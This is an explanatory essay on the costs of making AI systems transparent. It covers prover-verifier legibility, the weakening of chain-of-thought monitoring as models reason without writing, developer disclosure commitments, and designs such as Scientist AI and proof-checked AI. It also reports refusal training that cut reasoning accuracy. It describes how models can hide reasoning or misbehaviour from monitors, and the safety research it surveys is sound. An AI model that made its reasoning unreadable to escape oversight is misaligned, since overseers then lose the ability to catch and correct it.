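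Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people checked its solutions faster and more reliably. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's, and far more of them were correct. But it was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, and Kirchner and colleagues called this difference a legibility tax.

Part of that difference may come from the set-up. The two roles shared one network, and the helpful prover's accuracy fell at the end of each round, possibly because the sneaky role was learning to be wrong. Accuracy was still improving in later rounds. The verifier's size relative to the prover also mattered. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computation worked well, while one with a ten-thousandth made training unstable. One as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to check.

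Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose training for correctness and checkability separately. A solver learns only to be correct, and a second model then learns to translate its solutions into a checkable form without changing the answers. This preserves the solver's accuracy, but the developer has to pay for the second model.

The translation lets people check an answer, but it may have little to do with how the solver found the answer. Kirchner and colleagues also distinguish a legible solution, which people can verify, from an explanation of the model's reasoning. A legible solution may be enough for a mathematical proof, but it would not be enough for someone who wants to know why a model recommended one investment over another, or whether it has undisclosed aims.

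### Reasoning in internal vectors

Text can carry far less information than a model's internal activations. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a list of 4,096 activations, each stored in 16 bits, has room for 65,536, nearly 4,000 times as much. Much of that room may hold nothing useful, but the difference explains the appeal of designs that pass activations from one step of reasoning to the next without turning them into words. Such a model could do more work at each step and write much less, which would leave a monitor with little or nothing to read.

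A looped model is a partial move in this direction. It sends the activations through the same layers several times before it writes each token. Looping 24 layers four times gives the depth of a 96-layer network with the parameters of a 24-layer one. This saves memory, but the computation for each token quadruples compared with a single pass, so looping reduces the computation per answer only if it shortens answers or improves them enough to replace a larger model.

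*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two looped Ouro models on eight tasks, raising the number of loops from four to eight. The monitoring scores changed, and differences in task performance or reasoning length did not explain the changes. On most tasks, the models wrote about the same amount regardless of the number of loops. A developer therefore can't tell from the length of the reasoning whether extra loops have made it more or less revealing.

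No leading developer has confirmed that it sells a model that reasons in internal vectors. The closest case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) recounts a report by the news outlet The Information that a new technique had improved Astra's performance and may have made its thinking less visible. Others have described the technique as looping. OpenAI disputes the report. It says that Astra does not think in a hidden layer, and that the model writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, though nobody intended this.

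### Better prediction and less writing

OpenAI's own research offers an explanation that doesn't involve a secret technique. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied two abilities that could make written reasoning less informative. The first is solving problems without writing out the reasoning, and the second is controllability, a model's ability to shape what its reasoning shows.

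The ability to solve problems without writing improved as the perplexity of the base model fell. A base model is what developers have after pretraining on ordinary text, before they train it to reason or follow instructions. Perplexity is another way of stating the training loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 2.00 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.39, and a loss of 1.98 to about 7.24. Some architecture changes also improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies, since a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out. They still expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

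The link with perplexity suggests that this kind of transparency may be hard to preserve without making models less useful. With weight-sparse models and concept layers, developers accept a higher loss to make the network readable. With written reasoning, lowering the loss seems to be part of what makes the text less necessary. draganover (2026) compiles further evidence of a strong correlation in the forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, and asks every leading developer to publish how perplexity relates to the length of task its models can do without writing, as OpenAI has done. A correlation across models does not prove that perplexity itself is the cause, because developers usually improve many things at once. But a network that predicts text better has to do more work before each token, so the connection is not surprising.

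Monitors can catch a model's misbehaviour by reading its reasoning or its actions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, reported in December 2026 that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

### What developers have agreed to do

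Korbak's 2025 paper had about 40 authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, who signed as individuals. They called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity and asked developers to measure how much it reveals, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release. For example, a developer whose model's reasoning became less readable during training might go back to an earlier version. They also said that a developer that chose an architecture whose reasoning can't be read should explain why. They accepted that a developer could reasonably give up a little readability for a large improvement in the model's behaviour.

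Measurement has advanced furthest. In April 2026 OpenAI released most of its test data and the code for its monitorability score, as Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. The score multiplies the share of bad cases a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

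Other developers can now use the same tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Beam's results on two kinds of these tests. One kind measures whether a monitor can reconstruct the steps a model took, such as the chain of intermediate results in a proof. The other measures whether the monitor can detect behaviour such as inventing an answer. It compares 30 responses to a prompt that includes a particular intervention with 30 responses to the same prompt without it. Beam matched a rival model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on the first kind and on one test of the second kind.

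*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a fuller standard. It breaks monitoring into a sequence of five conditions, ending with the monitor catching the harm, and gives developers an indicator to report for each. If several indicators show a problem, the earliest shows where monitoring first failed. Outsiders would learn more from these indicators than from a single score, which can fall because the reasoning has become less revealing or because the monitor is weak.

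The EU's code of practice turns the 2025 request into a requirement to report to the EU's AI Office, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026). Reporting a decline in readability does not oblige a developer to reverse it, though.

### Traded away or lost by accident?

Astra shows how a loss of readable reasoning can be both a by-product and a decision. OpenAI says it did not intend the model to write less, and the link with perplexity makes this believable, since a developer pursuing better predictions for ordinary reasons would also get more unwritten reasoning. But OpenAI's tests found that Astra's reasoning contained less evidence of misbehaviour than that of earlier models. The forum essay *astra is hard to monitor* quotes this result from the system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model. OpenAI accepted the loss when it chose to sell the model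 anyway.

In OpenAI's defence, it measured and disclosed the decline, as the 2025 paper recommended, and that paper did not say readability must outweigh everything else. The essay objects that OpenAI still relies heavily on reading the reasoning and has no promising replacement, although it is investing in other methods. If that is right, the company has weakened a safeguard before it has another.

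A developer's options depend on why the model's reasoning is becoming harder to read. It can refuse to grade reasoning, and it can reject an architecture that reasons in vectors, giving up whatever efficiency the design offers. It can also return to an earlier version to undo damage from reinforcement learning. None of these steps helps much if the cause is better pretraining, because the improvement that lets the model work without writing out its reasoning is also what customers pay for. A developer could still offer a smaller model that writes more, or stop lowering perplexity for a while, but its product would be slower or less capable than it could have been.

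Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 paper, has warned against a race that leads to models nobody can monitor. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki proposes perplexity as a common measure for safety standards and for future efforts at pacing, or deliberately slowing the improvement of AI. OpenAI published its own figures even though they give competitors a clearer view of its progress. If perplexity does drive unwritten reasoning, an agreed perplexity limit would slow the loss of readability at every company that joined. Changes of architecture can also increase unwritten reasoning, so the companies would need to measure that ability directly as well.

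## Systems assembled from parts that can be checked

Three proposals restrict the whole system that a network belongs to, whereas the designs described so far restrict the network itself or the text it writes. Cognitive Emulation allows only steps that a person could follow, Scientist AI makes predictions but does not act on them, and guaranteed safe AI releases an answer only with a proof that the answer is safe.

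An invented medical case shows what each restriction rules out. A doctor wants help choosing the dose of a drug that a hospital patient will receive every 12 hours. The drug is dangerous above 10 mg per litre of blood, and a 200 mg dose raises the level by 4 mg per litre. Most patients clear at least half of the drug from their blood before the next dose.

### Only steps a person could follow

*Cognitive Emulation* (2023) sets out the London start-up Conjecture's plan for AI that would, for example, play chess well by the same kind of thinking that makes a person play well. Conjecture uses "Magic" to mean any computation that works for reasons nobody understands. Its systems would use as little Magic as possible and keep track of where it occurs. Conjecture compares this to the programming language Rust, which prevents certain memory errors except in code that programmers mark as "unsafe".

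A system of this kind might choose the dose as follows:

1. A small language model finds the patient's weight, kidney test and other medicines in the doctor's notes. Nobody can fully explain this step, so the system flags it.
2. Ordinary code looks up the standard dose for that weight.
3. More code lowers the dose if the kidney test is poor, and checks a list of dangerous drug combinations.
4. A pharmacist reads the steps and approves or corrects them.

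If the dose is wrong, the pharmacist can find the step that caused the mistake. But training a network on millions of medical records might reveal that an odd combination of a dozen test results predicts that a patient will clear the drug slowly. A system built with Cognitive Emulation could not use that pattern until someone had turned it into steps that people can follow.

Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) accepts this loss. It rules out ever-larger models, autonomous agents (systems that pursue goals on their own), large opaque networks, and training a network end to end to choose actions. Conjecture concedes that the results will be less powerful than the superintelligent systems other companies want to build, and writes that "this is the point". The original proposal also concedes that its path is slower, and mentions the chess program Deep Blue, which needed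 a lot of specialized human work and was much weaker than AlphaZero, a later program that learned by playing against itself.

By December 2024 Conjecture had built some of the tools. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, by its co-founders Leahy and Alfour (2024), describes Tactics, a platform for running small programs that call language models, and CTAC, a programming language for writing them. They call CTAC an early proof of concept. They also wanted to train an "empty" language model on patterns but not facts, so that developers could add facts one at a time and check what the model learned from each. Training one was too expensive. Cognitive Emulation is the last of the roadmap's five phases, so we cannot tell from these tools how much performance a finished system would lose.

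Some readers of *Cognitive Emulation* doubted that anyone could finish such a system. One replied on the forum LessWrong that it would be harder to build than other advanced AI, and that it resembled pre-deep-learning AI, which had achieved little until researchers switched to Magic.

Leahy and Alfour's roadmap offers Voyager as a partial answer. In this system, GPT-4 plays the video game Minecraft by writing short programs, and it reuses old programs in new ones. Voyager can therefore do more without a larger model, and people can read everything it adds. However, Leahy and Alfour point out that its library of programs became untidy, starting with sensible ones such as "mineCoalOre" and later including "mineFiveCoalOresV2". A system can become hard to understand even if each part is readable, and they treat this as an unsolved problem.

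### Predictions without actions

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose Scientist AI, a system that explains the world without trying to change it. It has a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They suggest using it to help scientists, to check the actions of AI agents, and to help design safer AI. In June 2025, Yoshua Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it (Booth, 2025, *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*).

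An overview by LawZero divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the actions open to a system. Scientist AI is meant to have the intelligence without the goals. The most detailed design so far comes from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, and has three stages:

1. **Ingest.** Software turns documents and data into statements that are either true or false. It separates what someone claimed from what someone measured. An article that calls 300 mg safe becomes a record that its authors made this claim in a certain journal on a certain date, while a blood test can count as an observation.
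2. **Predict.** A neural network, the Predictor, learns to estimate how likely a statement is, given the evidence. A second learned part, the Explainer, can suggest other statements that bear on the question.
3. **Deploy.** Ordinary code decides whether to release the answer.

Suppose the doctor asks how likely a 300 mg dose is to push the patient above the danger level. The Explainer suggests the statement "this patient's kidneys are impaired". The Predictor gives that a probability of 30%, and puts the danger at 40% if it is true and 2% if it is false. The overall estimate is

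0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 2% = 13.4%

A doctor who knows from a recent test that the patient's kidneys are healthy can use the 2% instead. The intermediate statement makes the answer easier to check and correct. But the doctor still has to decide how much risk is acceptable and whether to prescribe the drug.

Before releasing an answer, the code asks the Predictor how likely harm is if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. It compares the two on a scale called log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. If the estimates are 2% and 1%, the difference is

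ln(0.02/0.98) − ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 0.70

With a threshold of 0.5, the code would withhold the answer. With a threshold of 1, it would release it.

The Predictor only learns to explain a fixed set of data, and its training must never reward it for what happens after someone uses a prediction. This rules out reinforcement learning that rewards a model for bringing about particular outcomes in the world. For example, if a hospital rewarded a system whenever doctors liked its answers, the system could learn to understate risks.

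Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a Predictor that causes serious harm despite the final check. To cause such harm, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. If errors were independent and equally likely to go in either direction, the chance of 30 errors all understating harm would be about one in a billion. A network's errors are not independent, so the proof instead assumes that dangerous Predictors are rare at the start of training and that training does not steer towards them. The researchers argue for the first assumption but do not prove it.

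The proof also leaves out misuse and honest mistakes. It measures safety against the best conclusions the available data support, which may be wrong. If the data contain no sign that a drug harms people with a rare condition, an honest Predictor will miss the danger.

In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero announced that there was "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". This is plausible within the design, because the honesty that makes predictions accurate also makes deception unlikely. But it does not mean that Scientist AI will be as useful as an ordinary model. Its performance depends on separate assumptions about how well a network can approximate the ideal probabilities, and according to the 2025 paper, reaching them fully could take a very large amount of computing. A system that withholds answers and takes no action can also be less useful, no matter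 how accurate it is.

The researchers have specified the first stage only as a list of requirements and have not yet written a complete algorithm for it. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the assumptions. LawZero (2025) also announced a grant from the Gates Foundation for safety benchmarks and algorithms, and named drug discovery among the possible uses. How much usefulness a Scientist AI would lose by being transparent is unknown until someone trains a full one and compares it with an ordinary model.

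### No answer without a proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, the specification sets out what counts as safe, and the verifier establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model. This guarantee may be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model should cover every effect relevant to safety and, where feasible, err on the side of caution, but it need not describe everything.

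For the drug, the world model could assume that every patient clears at least half of the drug between doses. The specification could require the level to stay at or below 10 mg per litre. An AI system might then propose 200 mg with this proof:

1. The first dose raises the level to 4.
2. If the level after any dose is at most 8, at most 4 remains when the next dose is due.
3. The next dose adds 4, so the level is again at most 8.
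4. The level therefore never exceeds 8, however many doses the patient takes.

A small program can check these steps without any information about the network that proposed the dose. People still can't see why the network chose 200 mg, but they can see why the dose is safe if the assumptions are true.

The drawback appears at 300 mg, where each dose adds 6 and the level of a patient who clears exactly half would approach 12. The system cannot prove that this dose is safe, so it does not report that it is. A patient who clears 70% would never rise above about 8.6 and might need the larger dose, but the cautious model does not distinguish between the two patients. The specification can also be too weak. A dose of zero satisfies it, so someone has to add a requirement that the drug works.

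### What ARIA has shown

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has backed this idea with £59 million. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), its programme set out in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should reach users only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies its outputs. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams began work on applications.

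ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. In late 2025 it cancelled an £18 million award for the machine-learning part. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA also cancelled the second round of projects that would have controlled physical systems. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. Ammann, Dalrymple's successor, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

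The programme now focuses on cybersecurity and on tools for writing and checking proofs. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that real software and hardware are secure. The projects' targets include code that runs on millions of Android devices and systems for containing AI agents.

The work closest to the dosing example concerns the supply of medicines. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of how drugs reach patients. This is useful preparation, but nobody has to rely on a proof yet. ARIA had written that the programme's success would depend on showing that its gatekeeper worked in a safety-critical domain, and it postponed that test when it cancelled the second round. It cited the speed of AI progress and the politics of deployment, so the cancellation is not evidence that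 the mathematics failed.

### The falling price of proofs

Proving software correct used to be too expensive for most programs. In HACMS, an American military research project, engineers showed that verified components, such as the seL4 microkernel (the small core of an operating system), could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. But Ammann notes that the effort required has scaled poorly with the size of the software.

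AI systems now routinely write computer-checked proofs in mathematics, and the same skill applies to software. A proof covers every case the specification describes, whereas a test covers only the cases someone tried. Dalrymple pointed out that this makes a proof checker harder to cheat than a set of tests, so AI companies could use one to train better models. ARIA cancelled an award because it decided it no longer needed to pay £18 million for specialized machine learning, which is a sign that proofs are getting cheaper.

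Private investors are also funding this work. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*, describes a London start-up that raised $2.2 million for a tool that searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules. ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) presents how far the cost will fall for large programs as an open question. The agency planned projects in eight-week sprints so that teams could keep adjusting their goals.

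Some physical systems are too complicated for a conventional proof. For these, Ammann describes certificates, compact mathematical objects that are hard to find but much easier to check. An engineer might give every state of a power grid a number and show that the number keeps falling until the grid is stable. In the drug example, the statement that the level is at most 8 after every dose plays a similar role. A powerful AI system can search for a certificate and a small, trusted program can check it, so most of the work is in the search, which AI is making easier.

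### When the world model is wrong

A theorem about prime numbers describes the numbers themselves, so no later measurement can make it false. A proof about a drug dose can fail in practice because it relies on equations that may not match how the patient's body behaves. Software falls between these cases, since the verifier has the exact text of the program but must still make assumptions about the chip that runs it.

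Suppose a patient with undiagnosed kidney disease clears only 30% of the drug between doses. After four doses of 200 mg, the levels are 4, 6.8, about 8.8 and about 10.1, so the fourth dose takes the patient past the limit. The proof contains no mistake, but its assumption was false. Over many doses, the level approaches the rise per dose divided by the share cleared:

| Dose | Rise per dose (mg per litre) | Limit if the patient clears 50% | Limit if the patient clears 30% |
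|---|---|---|---|
| 150 mg | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 200 mg | 4 | 8 | 13.3 |
| 300 mg | 6 | 12 | 20 |

One remedy is a more cautious world model. If it allows for patients who clear only 30%, the largest dose that can be proved safe is 150 mg. This makes the guarantee more reliable, but a patient who clears half, as originally assumed, would then reach at most 6 instead of 8, which might be too little to treat the illness.

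ARIA's programme also includes monitoring while a system is in use, to check whether observations agree with the world model. Here the model predicts that at most 2 mg per litre will remain before the second dose. A blood test that finds 2.8 mg per litre would show that the assumption is false two doses before the level would become dangerous, so the hospital could stop in time. This works because the drug builds up slowly. Monitoring would help much less with an action that does all its damage at once.

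Making proofs easier to produce does not make either remedy easier. Finding out how quickly this patient clears the drug takes a blood test, however many proofs an AI system can check. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as proof-writing scales up, and ARIA is spending part of its budget on better ways for people to examine them. Most of the effort in verification may therefore go into deciding what to prove and finding out whether the assumptions are true.

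### The network inside the system

Systems built under any of the three proposals can still contain an opaque network, which may do the hardest part of the work. For example, a developer could write a "cognitive program" whose only line asks a language model for the right dose. Anyone could read the program, but it wouldn't show how the model chose the dose. One of Conjecture's readers on LessWrong argued that dividing a system into components does not make it interpretable, and that the developer has to show that each design is. Conjecture's answer is to keep the opaque steps few and clearly marked, which helps only if they are also small.

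In Scientist AI, the Predictor is a neural network, and nobody can trace how it arrived at 30% for impaired kidneys. Much like a concept layer, the Explainer puts readable statements near the end of a computation that is otherwise unread. Bengio and colleagues expect the system's theories to be interpretable for the same reason that human scientific theories usually are, but they base their case for safety on how the network learns, not on people reading it. If their assumptions are correct, this could make the Predictor trustworthy without making it transparent.

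The objection is weakest against guaranteed safe AI, because a correct proof is equally good whoever or whatever found it. Ammann writes that the approach is meant to work without blind trust in the AI systems that help with it, but that how much they can help still depends on how reliable and aligned they are. For example, if the same AI system also drafts the specification, it could leave out a danger, and the proof would not cover it.

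### Turning a predictor into an agent

Scientist AI avoids acting, but its users could make it part of an agent. For example, a hospital could write a short program that queries the Predictor about every dose from 50 to 400 mg, sends the most promising one to an infusion pump, and feeds the next blood test back as new evidence. A program that searches many options would also tend to pick those whose dangers the Predictor had underestimated.

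Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that someone could turn the system into an unguarded agent by repeatedly asking it how to achieve a goal and reporting the results. They proposed checks based on Scientist AI itself, security measures to control who can use it, and laws. The 2026 design goes further and places any necessary agency in separate code that people can inspect. This would improve transparency, since an inspector could read the hospital program's goal, while an ordinary AI agent's goals may be hidden in its parameters. However, the mathematical argument covers only the Predictor, so it does not show that such an agent would be safe.

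Many customers want agents, and LawZero is researching agentic versions of its system. It also offers Scientist AI as a check on agents that other companies build. An agent would propose an action, the Predictor would estimate the risk of harm, and code would block the action if that risk were too high. The agent's owner would pay for an extra prediction before each action and lose some speed, but could still use the agent.

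Guaranteed safe AI allows AI systems to act from the start. Ammann describes systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, and the guarantee covers all three working together. In a hospital, a neural network could adjust an infusion pump while the monitor tracked the blood level, and a simple backup program could take over if the readings left the range assumed in the proof. A buyer would get an agent with a guarantee, but only for a task that can be described well in mathematics. ARIA lists medical devices among its later ambitions, after it has shown what proofs can do for software.

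## The argument that safety and usefulness conflict for a time

A hospital that insists on a provably safe controller for its infusion pumps has to do without a more capable one in the meantime. Most of the designs described so far ask for a similar sacrifice, and the people who build them hope that research will make it smaller. This suggests that safety and usefulness conflict, but only temporarily. The argument has four premises:

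1. The most useful models today are opaque.
2. Making them transparent costs something now.
3. Research will lower this cost.
4. Buyers and investors reward usefulness now.

It concludes that, for a period, the safer choice is the less useful one.

The conclusion also depends on transparent models being safer, but transparency improves safety only if someone examines the model, recognizes a fault and knows how to correct it. Researchers who tried to fix medical errors by editing Steerling's concepts could read the concepts but could not correct the errors. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) points out that people do not usually want interpretability for its own sake.

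### Why the most useful models are opaque

The first premise is true of language models, but not of all models. According to *Disciplining Deliberation*, accuracy and interpretability conflict only when none of the accurate models is interpretable. On the FICO loan data, several accurate models were interpretable.

Researchers still don't understand most of what is inside leading language models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet.

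But developers have also spent far more money on opaque models. Steerling's main training run cost a tiny fraction of a leading developer's budget. The gap between Steerling and the best models is therefore due to investment as well as design, so the first premise gives little support to the second.

### What transparency costs now

Direct measurements support the second premise better, but the results vary enormously. OpenAI's weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of equal capability. Nobody has made the same measurement for Steerling by comparing it with an identical model that lacks the concept module. Interpreting a model after it has been trained doesn't make it less useful.

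Understanding a model can even lead to a better one. Researchers studying transformers found induction heads, attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) credits this discovery with influencing Mamba, which belongs to a different family of networks that had lacked such a mechanism. But the researchers found induction heads in ordinary opaque transformers, so the example supports spending money on interpretability more than selling a weaker but readable model.

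### Turning a cost into a delay

A compute multiple is easier to judge as a delay. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, defines effective compute as training computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms and data. Suppose that the effective compute available to developers grows tenfold a year. After t years they have 10^t times as much as today. A readable model with a compute multiple of k matches today's opaque model when 10^t equals k, so

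lag in years = log₁₀(k)

A multiple of 2 means a lag of about 3.6 months, a multiple of 100 means two years, and a multiple of 1,000 means three years. On the rough conversion used earlier, a 1% higher loss corresponds to a multiple of 1.22, which means a lag of about one month.

Tenfold growth is an assumption, and probably a cautious one. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, software efficiency would only have to double each year to reach a factor of ten. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of roughly three to four times a year. The essay from Epoch AI gives a best guess of ten times, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

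For growth by a factor of g each year, the lag is log(k)/log(g). The table combines fivefold growth in computation with software gains of 2, 3 and 10 times a year:

| Compute multiple | Growth of 10× a year | Growth of 15× a year | Growth of 50× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 months | 3.1 months | 2.1 months |
| 10 | 12 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| 100 | 24 months | 20 months | 14 months |
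| 1,000 | 36 months | 31 months | 21 months |

Growth could also slow. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If training computation slowed to that rate and software improved threefold a year, a multiple of 100 would mean a lag of about 27 months.

The formula assumes that readable models benefit from new software as much as opaque ones do. This is plausible for better training data, which Epoch AI suspects produced most of the recent gains. It is less plausible for improvements in architecture, which may not work in a network with unusual constraints.

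The formula also covers only training. If the readable model needs 100 times as much computation as an opaque model for every answer, the developer has to wait for answers to become cheaper. According to Epoch AI, chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, and with no other savings, the readable model's answers would take about 11.5 years to become as cheap as an opaque model's are today.

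A developer that only wants to reach a level others have already reached may get there sooner. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates, using subjective weights, that the computation needed to train a model to such a level falls by a factor of about 60 a year. A readable model that needs 100 times as much training computation as an opaque one could then match today's opaque model in about 13.5 months, with no increase in the training budget.

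Distillation, in which a new model learns from the output of an existing one, may account for some of this speed. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier model's capabilities with 3% of the training computation. But distillation requires an existing model, so a developer can use it to make a readable successor to an opaque model, but not to make the first model at a new level of ability readable.

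### A constant cost never goes away

If k stays at 100, a readable model will match today's best opaque model two years from now, but opaque models will also have improved by then. The lag stays at two years as long as growth continues at the same rate, so general progress in AI does not end the conflict. The conflict ends only if k falls towards 1 or buyers start paying for transparency.

Suppose that k is 10 today and growth is tenfold a year:

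| Years from now | Lag if k stays at 10 | Lag if k halves every year | Lag if k doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 8.4 months | 15.6 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 4.8 months | 19.2 months |
| 3 | 12 months | 1.2 months | 22.8 months |

If k grew tenfold every year, the lag would lengthen by a year every year, and the readable model would never improve.

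Ismail and colleagues expect their concept module to raise training costs by a small, constant proportion, but even that becomes expensive as training runs grow. According to Epoch AI, training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a 20% increase that adds $20 million to a training run today would add $245 million two years later.

A readable design could also fall further behind as computation grows, because some designs gain more from extra computation than others. Epoch AI discusses an experiment that compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of language network. To perform as well as a modern transformer, the LSTM needed 6.3 times the computation at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If computation grows tenfold each year, the lag increases from about 10 months to 17. A readable design with the same weakness would look practical in a small experiment but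 become too inefficient to compete at a large scale.

The evidence on transparency is mixed. Software proofs are becoming easier to produce. But in Anthropic's first SoLU experiment, the largest models lost the most performance, and written reasoning seems to become less necessary as prediction improves. OpenAI's researchers expect better training methods to make weight sparsity more efficient, but they doubt that hardware will help much. The third premise is therefore a reasonable hope for some designs but has little support for others.

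Even if k falls, it may fall too slowly. If it starts at 100 and halves every year, it takes about 6.6 years to reach 1. Amodei bet in 2025 that interpretability would reliably diagnose faults in very advanced models within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both estimates are right, the conflict would be temporary but would still cover the years when transparency mattered most.

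As a remedy, Amodei proposed using export controls on chips to give democratic countries a lead of one or two years over China, part of which they could "spend" on interpretability. By the lag formula, giving up one year of lead would offset a compute multiple of 10, and giving up two years would offset a multiple of 100, the low end of OpenAI's estimate for weight-sparse models.

### Safety training that customers preferred

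Critics of the argument reply that work on safety often makes a model more useful. Their best-known example is InstructGPT, from early 2022. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started with GPT-3, which could continue a text but often ignored what users asked for. They trained it in three stages:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them.
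2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each prompt, and a second model learned to predict the rankings.
3. The first model practised writing answers, and training rewarded those that the second model scored highly.

As Leike noted, the contractors preferred even the smallest InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. It also invented information about half as often (21% against 41%) on tasks where the answer should have used only information from the prompt. The last stage of training took 60 petaflop/s-days for the largest model, compared with 3,640 for training GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for one day.) With less than 2% more computation, OpenAI improved the model more than it would have by making it 100 times larger, at least on its customers' prompts.

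InstructGPT scored worse than GPT-3 on some public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, a loss known as an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction into the last stage of training, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on several tests. They considered this important because "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption".

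The example shows that customers will pay for a model that does what they ask. However, InstructGPT was as opaque as GPT-3, so the example doesn't show that they will pay for transparency. InstructGPT also wasn't safer in every respect. When the team asked for toxic text, it produced much more than GPT-3 did, because it was better at following instructions.

### Safety training that damaged reasoning

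Training a model to refuse harmful requests can have the opposite effect on usefulness. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, studied s1.1-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters that other researchers had trained to reason. They gave it 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and trained it on these five times over. One set of examples, DirectRefusal, used the same short piece of reasoning each time before refusing. The other, SafeChain, included long reasoning. The team then measured accuracy on difficult mathematics and science questions, and how often the model gave a harmful answer to a harmful request:

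| Stage of training | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model less accurate than it had been before it learned to reason. SafeChain removed about half of the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by only seven points. The SafeChain paper had reported that it could improve reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues could not confirm this.

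Two other models followed roughly the same pattern on the science questions, with one exception. SafeChain lowered the accuracy of a model called LIMO by about eight points without making it safer, as its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

The method was also crude. The DirectRefusal training took about ten minutes on eight GPUs and included no mathematics or science. A model trained only on short, identical reasoning may learn to stop reasoning. Huang and colleagues called the trade-off seemingly unavoidable, but only for this procedure, in which safety training comes after reasoning training.

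### How much of the loss later researchers recovered

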